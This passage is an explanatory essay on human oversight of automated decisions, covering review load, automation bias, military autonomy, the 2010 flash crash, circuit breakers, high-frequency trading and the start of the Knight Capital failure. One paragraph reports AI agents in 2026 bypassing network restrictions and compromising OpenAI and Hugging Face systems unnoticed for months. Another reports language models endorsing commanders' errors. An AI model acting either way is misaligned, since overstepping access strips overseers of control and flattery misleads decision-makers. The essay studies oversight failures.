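# Automated decisions in markets, policing and war, and when humans stop intervening

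## How people lose the ability to intervene

In automated decision-making, a machine makes all or most of a decision that a person used to make. Trading programs buy and sell shares. Police software compares a face on a camera with stored photographs and suggests a name. Air defence computers classify an approaching object as friend or enemy, and some can fire at it. The organisations that run these machines usually keep a person in the process to notice wrong decisions and stop them.

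A stop button alone does not give a person control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the governance of AI companies, defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Under its definitions, technical control exists if there is a working way to stop the machine, and institutional control exists if somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to use it. People lose institutional control mainly when harm arrives before anyone can react, when the machine produces more decisions than its reviewers can examine, or when a reviewer, even with plenty of time, accepts the machine's proposals without question.

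### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe the person's part by its relation to "the loop", meaning the process of decision. The phrase is old. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA already divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, as DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop*. Present usage has three positions:

- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot act until a person approves the action.
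- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with no person able to approve or stop the individual action.

In practice, the first two differ when the person does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or overworked. The machine waits if that person is in the loop but keeps running if they are on the loop.

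The labels can suggest more human control than a system really has. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, applied them to weapons. It treats a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department's directive of the same period has a separate term for human-supervised weapons, but its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) pointed out.

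DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the vocabulary, partly because a person's position depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but merely monitors and is on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the next car. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to accompany piloted fighters, and a former Air Force secretary described the pilot as "calling plays" for them. The pilot might count as in the loop or on it, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

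Tying the label to a single action (one trade, one arrest, one shot) removes much of this ambiguity. The pilot who called the play is not in the loop for a missile that the drone selects and fires ten minutes later. DiNapoli's other objection, that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, is harder to meet. Someone who presses "approve" every two seconds counts as in the loop. To judge whether that person controls anything, one has to know how long each decision takes, how many other decisions are waiting and what the person does with the time.

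### The decision cycle

When soldiers talk about the loop, they usually mean the OODA loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel: observe, orient, decide, act. A commander observes events, orients himself by working out what they mean, decides and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. Boyd had in mind a contest in which the side that completes its cycle sooner changes the situation before the other can finish its own, though whether the slower side must therefore lose is disputed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pursued this advantage in the mid-2000s with Deep Green, a project to generate courses of action for commanders and predict their results, which Kania (2017) describes in *Battlefield Singularity*. Orientation is hard to speed up. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* cites the US Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision is more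 than a computation, because recognising the essence of a problem takes awareness. It also reports a fear that in future "hyperwar" human decisions may be almost entirely absent from the cycle.

### Too little time

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960) that people can lose the ability to interfere with a machine even though they made it. A machine can escape its owner's control without being more intelligent than he is, if it finishes before he understands what it is doing. The owner's criticism, however sound, then comes too late to matter. Wiener compared him to a driver who sees a wall and reacts after the car has hit it. He recommended that human understanding develop in step with the machine's performance.

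One can write the condition as a sum. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of a harmful action and the moment when nobody can prevent its effect any longer. Intervention works only if

*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.*

Suppose a pump begins to overfill a tank, which will spill 60 seconds after the gauge first reads high. The operator needs 15 seconds to notice the gauge, 25 to check that it is not faulty, 5 to decide and 10 to close the valve. This takes 55 seconds in total, so the tank does not spill. If the site's rules require the operator to call a manager first, and the call takes 20 seconds, the tank spills even though nobody was careless. If a new pump works twice as fast, the operator has only 30 seconds, and the tank spills even if the decision is instant, because noticing the gauge, checking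 it and closing the valve take 50 seconds.

The time people have to intervene depends on how soon a decision's effect becomes irreversible, not on how fast the machine decides. Software may reject a claim for benefits in a thousandth of a second, but if the payment is not due for three weeks, an official has three weeks to correct the mistake. In high-frequency trading, programs react within milliseconds and the effect follows almost immediately. Even when people have enough time, they may not know that they need to intervene. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the line at any point in those months, but he lacked the information that would have made him do it. Wiener likened this to ataxia, a disorder in which a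 patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because they send back no sense of position.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) bypassed network restrictions in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, about two months later.

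*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides control into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and lists lagging indicators and badly timed actions among the ways the cycle fails. Looking at these stages helps show where an organisation can save time. Better instruments help people detect a problem sooner, and training helps them understand it faster. A rule made beforehand can remove the need for a human decision at the time. Circuit breakers on a stock exchange, for example, halt trading automatically when prices move too far too fast, so nobody has to decide in a panic. However, such rules cover only the kinds of trouble their designers foresaw.

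The timing condition can still matter when a person is in the loop, because the system waits for approval and waiting can do harm. An air defence crew that takes a minute to approve a shot at a missile 40 seconds away has in effect decided not to shoot. This time pressure is the usual reason for moving people from in the loop to on the loop.

### Too many decisions

Even where no single decision is urgent, a machine can produce more of them than people can examine. The number that each reviewer must judge in a given time is the review load, and simple arithmetic gives the time available for each:

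*time per decision = reviewers × working time ÷ decisions.*

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day without a break have 4,800 minutes between them. If the machine produces 1,600 outputs a day, they can spend three minutes on each. If it produces 5,000, they can spend about 58 seconds. The procedure hasn't changed, and the organisation can still truthfully say that a person checks every case, but reviewers have about two-thirds less time for each one. The organisation would need 32 reviewers to restore the three minutes.

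It could also keep the ten reviewers and require three minutes per case. They would then clear 1,600 cases a day and leave 3,400 unreviewed. After five days, 17,000 cases would be waiting, more than ten days' work, and the queue would still be growing. If a decision causes harm within that delay, the review comes too late to prevent it. Sampling, the other common response, keeps the checks thorough but leaves most outputs with no human check.

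The daily average also makes the system look better than it is, because work seldom arrives evenly. If half of the 5,000 outputs come in a single hour, as they might during a riot or an air raid, the ten reviewers have about 14 seconds for each. An organisation that plans its staffing by the average will have too few reviewers when errors are likely to do the most harm.

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI companies. They want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one, so that outsiders can see whether checking is falling behind, though these figures would not show how good the checks are.

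### Time enough, but no challenge

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. A reviewer who agrees with the machine is not necessarily biased, since the machine may be right and the reviewer may have checked. Giving reviewers more time helps to distinguish automation bias from overload. Overloaded reviewers should catch more errors when they get three minutes instead of one, but reviewers who have stopped looking will catch few more even with ten.

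Reviewers can easily get into the habit of approving outputs unread. Suppose the machine is right 99 times in 100 and each reviewer judges 160 outputs a day. On average, between one and two will be wrong. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right about the other 158 or so, finish early, and look no worse than a careful colleague to a manager who counts only completed cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative measure of control is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. This number is useful, but a low one could mean either that the machine is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. An employer can distinguish the two by slipping in outputs known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer approves.

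Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, found a similar drift among people who operate AI agents. As the agents prove useful, operators read their outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. The finding is based on a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists, so it reflects informed judgement and does not measure how often the drift occurs or how far it goes.

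Language models pose a further problem because they tend to agree with their users. According to the South China Morning Post, an article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, warned that models may endorse a user's blatant errors and so make command decisions worse. A commander who mistakes this agreement for an independent second opinion grows more confident without having learned anything, and a later reviewer sees a human and a machine in agreement.

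### From Wiener to the "battlefield singularity"

Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might pursue a win under those rules even if the country did not survive. Slowing the machine down would remove that danger only if the extra time let somebody notice the mistake.

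The idea that machines would become too fast for people to supervise had entered professional military debate by the time *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College, published Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). The best-known version came from China. Kania traces it to a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who expected artificial intelligence to bring about a "singularity" on the battlefield, when the human mind can no longer keep pace with the fighting. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping final authority but no longer taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned and administered. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) brought the phrase to a wider readership and compared battlefields with stock markets,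 which have circuit breakers that battlefields lack.

Chen was making a forecast that not all Chinese writers share. Kania found no settled doctrine in the Chinese military and noticed a tendency towards perhaps irrational enthusiasm about AI. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, cites Chinese articles which hold that AI cannot currently replace humans completely, and Beijing has said repeatedly that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions. In the United States, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air defence command, also recommended moving humans from in the loop to on the loop. He told a Senate committee in February 2020 that this would let forces decide "at the speed of relevance". DiNapoli records that four years later the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to have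 a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

When a commander moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, the machine no longer has to wait for approval. But the commander is no faster. To stop a wrong shot, he must still detect, understand, decide and act in the time available, and he may now have many more shots to watch. Chin and colleagues observe that losing control of a lower-level matter need not mean losing control at a higher level. A commander who cannot judge each shot can still limit the area, the duration and the kinds of target, and can call off the mission. Those limits may be enough where people can repair the damage from a single wrong shot, but they are a poor substitute for control over each shot where a wrong one kills someone.

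## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered most of the loss within about 36 minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 998.5 points, or about 9 per cent. The people who ran the trading programs could have switched them off at any time, but the steepest part of the fall lasted about four minutes, and many of them could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real.

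The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their account begins with one large sale of E-minis. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because if prices fall, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

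### A selling rule that sped itself up

The Greek debt crisis had already frightened investors, prices were swinging and buyers were growing scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

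On an ordinary day such a rule stops a large seller from swamping the market, since the program sells little when trading is quiet and more when it is busy. The rule depends on there being plenty of willing buyers when trading is heavy. On 6 May much of the heavy trading came from high-frequency traders, who hold small positions for short periods. They bought the fund's contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, which made the program sell faster. Kyle, an economist who studied the trading records, describes this feedback in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* and thinks it probably made the sale depress prices further.

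A small invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens. Suppose also that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. Then

*volume this minute = 10,000 + k × program's sales this minute*

*program's sales next minute = 0.09 × volume this minute.*

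The program's sales, in contracts per minute, depend heavily on *k*:

| Minute | No resale (k = 1) | Some resale (k = 6) | Heavy resale (k = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 | grows without limit |

If each contract sold changes hands *k* times, it adds *k* contracts to the volume and therefore 0.09 × *k* contracts to the next minute's sales. If that product is below 1, the selling rate levels off. If it is above 1, which happens when *k* is more than about 11, the rate keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts. In the real market, other people's trading varied, and nobody has a reliable figure for *k*.

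The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. Kyle notes that this was fast compared with other sales of similar size. The same company had made one of those sales, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The company could have avoided the mistake of 6 May without having to react quickly, by putting a price limit into the program before starting it.

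### Five seconds in Chicago

Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit when two things that should cost the same have different prices. They bought the cheap futures while selling shares or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares of the S&P 500 and whose units trade like a single share. SPY also fell by about 3 per cent.

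The lack of real buyers was clearest just before the end. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading in the E-mini, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting at the exchange covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace until then, the fund's program alone could have used them up in under half a minute.

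At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stopped the market for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for a different kind of feedback, from stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level, and many investors leave them with a broker as protection. In a falling market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard tripped if a chain of these orders would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then reopened the market with an auction to find a single starting price, as it does every day.

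When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The CFTC and SEC found that selling pressure had eased during the pause and buying interest had grown. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong in a market, although a trader already watching could have sent or withdrawn an order. The pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the resales and letting buy orders collect, but the price may have been about to turn anyway.

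The fund's program kept selling throughout the recovery. According to the exchange, the fund finished its sale in about 20 minutes and sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising. That works out at some 40,000 contracts in seven minutes, about twice the earlier rate. So fast selling pushed the price down while buyers were missing, but not after they returned.

### One cent for a share of Accenture

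No single pause covered the shares, because American shares trade on many exchanges at once and in 2010 each exchange had its own rules for handling sharp price moves. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share whose price moved too quickly, but traders' programs could send their orders to other venues with even fewer buyers. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011), in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?*, list the results for three companies. 3M reached its low at 2:45:47, and Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37, down nearly 37 per cent, at 2:47:15. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the futures had turned.

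Accenture shares sold for one cent, though nobody had decided they were worth so little. Firms whose business is quoting prices sometimes posted a "stub quote", an offer to buy at a cent or to sell at an absurdly high price, to fill a place in the system when they did not want to trade. After the genuine buyers had gone, a customer's order to sell at the best available price went to the stub quote. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, told Congress that human involvement would probably have prevented these trades. Between 2:40 and 3:00 the exchanges carried out over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds, many for ordinary investors, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.

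The buyers had left partly because many trading firms had safety systems that stopped their trading automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to find out whether a data feed had failed and what the firm already owned. Some firms resumed on a smaller scale and others withdrew from the market. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but it left fewer buyers for the sellers who were still trading. In Chicago, by contrast, the pause had stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

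People did most of their useful work in the next 15 minutes. According to the CFTC and SEC, prices became orderly again once traders had had "time to react and verify the integrity of their data and systems". By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

The exchanges also cancelled the trades made at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price. Exchanges can undo some mistakes this way, which makes the intervention window considerably longer than in air defence, where a crew cannot recall a missile that has hit. But the exchanges chose the threshold after the trades had taken place, and an investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the earlier price got nothing back. Lee and colleagues add that traders who buy during a crash help to end it, but have less reason to buy if the exchange may later cancel their purchases.

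### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed a large automated sale in a nervous market and said high-frequency trading then made the situation worse. The exchange's operator, CME Group, objected within a day. It said the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May, and that the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that the orders were a legitimate hedge and that the market had been falling well before they arrived. CME Group had already testified that May that its markets "functioned properly".

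These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because the total includes all the resales. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before. They found that the traders who normally buy and resell within the day, both high-frequency and slower, together never held more than 6,000 contracts net. The fund had sold 35,000 by the time of the pause and wanted to sell 75,000, so other investors had to take nearly all of them, and those investors appeared only after prices had dropped. CME Group's note *What Happened on May 6th* (2010) similarly relied on volume, treating heavy trading in the futures as a sign of liquidity, the ease of buying or selling without moving the price. At the peak, trading in the futures was nearly eight times that in SPY. But the figures for 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 show that volume was a poor measure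 of liquidity.

The exchange's other point is stronger, because if the fund made under 5 per cent of the sales in the worst minutes, other people's selling must have mattered too. Nanex, a company that sells market data, went further and argued that the fund's program only posted offers above the current price and waited for buyers to accept them, which would have put much less downward pressure on the price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that contradicts this. It found that about half of the fund's orders were offers of this kind and the other half were orders to sell at once.

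Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. In a June 2010 survey, cited in slides from an early presentation of the Kirilenko study (also titled *The Flash Crash*), over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers saw too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributor. The trading records support a narrower criticism. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous days. Conventional market makers tend to cushion a fall in price by buying, whereas the high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. This did little harm on 3, 4 and 5 May. According to Kyle, on 6 May these traders first dampened the fall by buying and then made it worse by selling what they had bought, but their holdings were too small either to cause the crash or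 to prevent it.

Lee and colleagues found no direct link between the crash and high-frequency trading itself. In their earlier simulation of a market, trading broke down once trend-following programs made up somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent of participants. They therefore blamed the similarity of the programs more than their speed. The simulation shows how such a crash can happen, but it is weaker evidence that this one happened that way.

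Almost five years later the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used software to place large orders to sell E-minis and cancel them before anyone could buy. This practice, known as spoofing, makes other traders believe that heavy selling is coming. Shortly before the crash, Sarao's orders totaled about $200 million, and he replaced or changed them 19,000 times. The CFTC held him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. John Bates compared this in *Traders Magazine* to blaming lightning for starting a fire. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and one of spoofing, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea did not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

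Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and his view has held up best. The large sale mattered because buyers were already scarce, and the fast reselling mattered because the fund had tied its selling program to trading volume. Sarao's false orders may have helped to drive buyers away. Banning any one of these things might have made the crash milder without ruling out another.

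### Circuit breakers since 2010

American exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. A presidential commission had recommended trading halts to give traders time to communicate. The early rules set thresholds in points on the Dow, so as share prices rose, the same number of points represented a smaller percentage fall. On 27 October 1997, a drop of 550 points triggered the breaker and closed the New York exchange early. Arthur Levitt, then chair of the SEC, considered the halt unnecessary. Exchanges later switched to percentage thresholds, but the 9 per cent fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to halt the whole market.

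The first remedy was a circuit breaker for single shares. From June 2010, trading in a share stopped across the country for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent within the previous five. The SEC began with companies in the S&P 500 and in September added those in the Russell 1000, a broader index, and some exchange-traded funds. One weakness was that the breaker stopped trading only after somebody had traded at a wrong price. This happened on 16 June, when shares of the Washington Post Company became the first to trigger the new rule, apparently because of three mistaken trades.

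In 2013 exchanges therefore began to replace this rule with price bands, under a scheme called "limit up-limit down". A computer continually works out a share's average price over the last five minutes and sets a band around it. If the average is $50 and the band is 5 per cent, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. These limits would stop a share such as Accenture's from falling to a cent in one leap. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

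New limits for the whole market came in the same year. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and so does a 13 per cent fall, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. CME has also extended its own safeguards. Its *Velocity Logic* describes a pause triggered when a price moves too far within a set time, whether or not stop orders are involved.

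The single-share bands worked badly in their first severe test, on 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, though not by the 7 per cent needed to stop the whole market. Exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times that day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, many of which traded far below the value of the shares they held. Arbitrageurs normally close such a gap by buying the cheap fund and selling the shares. They cannot do this safely when trading in some of those shares has stopped, because they can neither sell them nor be sure what the basket is worth. A pause in the fund also prevents them from buying it. A band that works well for one share can therefore leave a linked product without buyers. Lee and colleagues had similarly argued that, in the 2010 crash, halts at different times in shares, futures and funds may have broken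 the links between them and made matters worse.

A halt of the whole market avoids much of this problem because it stops linked products together. The 7 per cent breaker tripped four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19. Each time, trading resumed and the fall never reached 13 per cent. The halts did not bring prices back. On 9 March, trading halted just after the opening, and the Dow still finished 7.79 per cent down. But a quick rebound would have been a poor test of success, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, whereas in May 2010 prices had stopped reflecting what investors thought companies were worth. The halts in March 2020 gave investors time to consider the news. It is impossible to tell from these four days whether prices would have fallen further without them.

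China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent move in the main index and a closure for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. The rules shut the market on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities suspended them from 8 January. Critics of circuit breakers have long warned of a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell as the price approaches a limit because they fear being unable to sell later. China's limits encouraged this, because an investor who came back from the first halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day. Under the American rules the gap is six points, and the next limit brings another 15-minute halt. The Chinese case is a strong argument against putting two limits close together, but it doesn't prove that halts cause panic, since prices were falling before the rules took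 effect.

In April 2025, when new American tariffs frightened investors across Asia, a circuit breaker stopped trading in Japanese stock futures. The American market also fell heavily over those days, but not by the 7 per cent that would have halted trading.

These rules all respond to price movements, so they give little protection against a crash that begins and ends within a second, too quickly for a pause to help. They also give little protection against a faulty program that buys thousands of shares at nearly normal prices and may ruin its owner before any circuit breaker trips.

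## Trading faster than human reaction, and the Knight Capital failure

Trading programs became too fast for people to follow because, on most exchanges, the first firm to react to a public change in price takes the whole profit from it, even if it is only a few millionths of a second ahead. People therefore no longer decide on individual trades, though they still choose which programs to run.

### Why the first firm takes everything

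Most exchanges keep a continuous limit order book. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. The exchange lists these offers, handles new messages one at a time as they arrive, and, when two orders have the same price, fills the earlier one first. Market makers, firms that quote prices for others to trade at, have to cancel their offers when those prices go out of date.

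Suppose a market maker in London offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00, and a jump in share futures in Chicago makes them worth £10.04. Four other firms see the jump at the same moment, and each sends an order to buy at £10.00 while the market maker sends a cancellation. Nobody gains if the exchange handles the cancellation first, but if it handles a buy order first, the firm that sent it gains £40 at the market maker's expense. When all five are equally fast, the market maker loses four times in five, so each jump costs it £32 on average. It recovers the money by quoting slightly worse prices to everybody.

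Economists call this latency arbitrage. A firm that becomes slightly faster than the other four wins every time until the others buy the same equipment. Each firm then has a one in five chance again, but all five have paid for the upgrade.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of exchanges for this spending. They studied the E-mini and SPY, the futures contract and the fund that fell together in May 2010. The two prices stop moving together at intervals of a millisecond, so a program that sees one change can trade the other before it follows. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, one of the US regional central banks, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the opportunities stayed as profitable as before. Competition usually reduces an easy profit, but here it only raised the speed a firm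 needed to earn it.

### Races of a few microseconds

Budish and his co-authors estimated that the trade between the E-mini and SPY was worth about $75 million a year, but nobody knew how to extend that estimate to the whole market. Ordinary market data don't show when a firm tries to buy an outdated offer and arrives too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include the notices sent to firms whose attempts failed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, O'Neill's employer, used its legal powers to get the records. They contain about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. The researchers looked for moments when several participants tried to trade the same share at the same price and only some succeeded.

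The study found 537 races a day for an average share among the 100 largest companies, about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). These margins are so small that in about 4 per cent of races the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, and won because of random delays in the exchange's computers.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money one second later. But races accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume in the largest shares. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, largely by taking outdated offers from participants outside the six.

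Other investors pay for this through worse prices. Race profits came to 0.53 basis points of all trading outside the races, or 53 pence on every £10,000. Investors were paying just over 3 basis points for the ability to trade immediately, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the sum at stake at £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange, so it indicates only the rough scale. They think large investors should worry about the cost but ordinary households need not. They also note that computerised trading as a whole has made trading cheaper than it was when people traded on exchange floors.

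### Price jumps shorter than a second

The race for speed also raised the fear that prices could collapse before anyone noticed. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices on several exchanges from January 2006 to February 2011 for very short jumps. A jump counted if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such jumps, or about 14 per trading day. In November 2009, shares of the bond insurer Ambac fell by 14 per cent in 25 milliseconds.

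A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Most people need about a second to notice a signal and react. Johnson and his co-authors found that the pattern of price jumps changed at similar durations. The sizes of jumps longer than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size always makes jumps rarer by the same factor. This pattern broke down once the researchers included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950. There were also about ten times as many jumps lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The researchers concluded that people and machines together set prices over longer periods, but that below these times the market enters an "all-machine phase".

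Their explanation is crowding. In their model, traders all watch the same recent price movements, and each follows whichever of its strategies has lately done best. Few traders use the same strategy when there are more possible strategies than traders, but when there are far fewer, many traders share one and so buy or sell together without having agreed to. A program that must react within milliseconds has to be simple and can take account of only a little of the past, which leaves fewer possible strategies. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings about four times as large in a crowded market, but only twice as large in an uncrowded one. A possible remedy, based on the model, is to add a few traders whose strategies run against the popular ones.

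The model reproduces the pattern in the data, but records of who traded would be better evidence. Johnson and colleagues did not have those records and accepted that other explanations might fit. They also noted that the ten shares with the most jumps all belonged to financial institutions, and suggested a link with the financial crisis of those years. That link is weak evidence for an all-machine phase, because bank shares were unstable during the crisis anyway.

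Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, have a simpler explanation: too few orders were waiting. Using the same limits on size and duration, they found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded American shares each year. Part of the increase came from a short squeeze on 28 January 2021, when investors who had bet on a fall had to buy shares to limit their losses and so pushed the price up further. That day had 492 jumps, a third of the year's total, and 444 of them were in American Airlines. The other days of 2021 still had 969 jumps.

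The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before a jump, as it does when few orders are waiting. The largest moves in the quoted price tended to follow small amounts of trading. Most jumps came just after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4:00 p.m., when traders cancel many orders. Suppose offers to buy a share start at $50.00 and go down by the cent, and traders cancel all those above $49.50. The next order to sell at the best available price, however small, then lowers the share price by 1 per cent.

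Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it makes little difference whether people or programs do the trading, since both can cancel orders. But they had no records of who traded either. They inferred their conclusion because the jumps followed a similar course in years with different amounts of high-frequency trading, and they do not rule out other causes. The two explanations are compatible, because programs with similar rules might all cancel their orders at the same moment and leave the market thin.

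Whichever explanation is right, nobody can stop such a jump once it has begun. Some prices recovered after a single trade, and others had barely recovered after 100. People can only cancel bad trades afterwards or make jumps less likely beforehand, for example by encouraging traders to leave more orders in place.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how a faulty program cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning. Knight's staff had about 45 minutes to respond, so slow reflexes do not explain the loss. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

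The program, called SMARS, received customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders that it sent to exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

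In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to begin on 1 August. The code reused an on-off marker that had once activated Power Peg, an old function Knight meant to delete at the same time. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed that the eighth server would still run Power Peg in response to the marker.

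The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff. The 97 emails mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They had almost an hour and a half to correct the eighth server before the market opened at 9:30.

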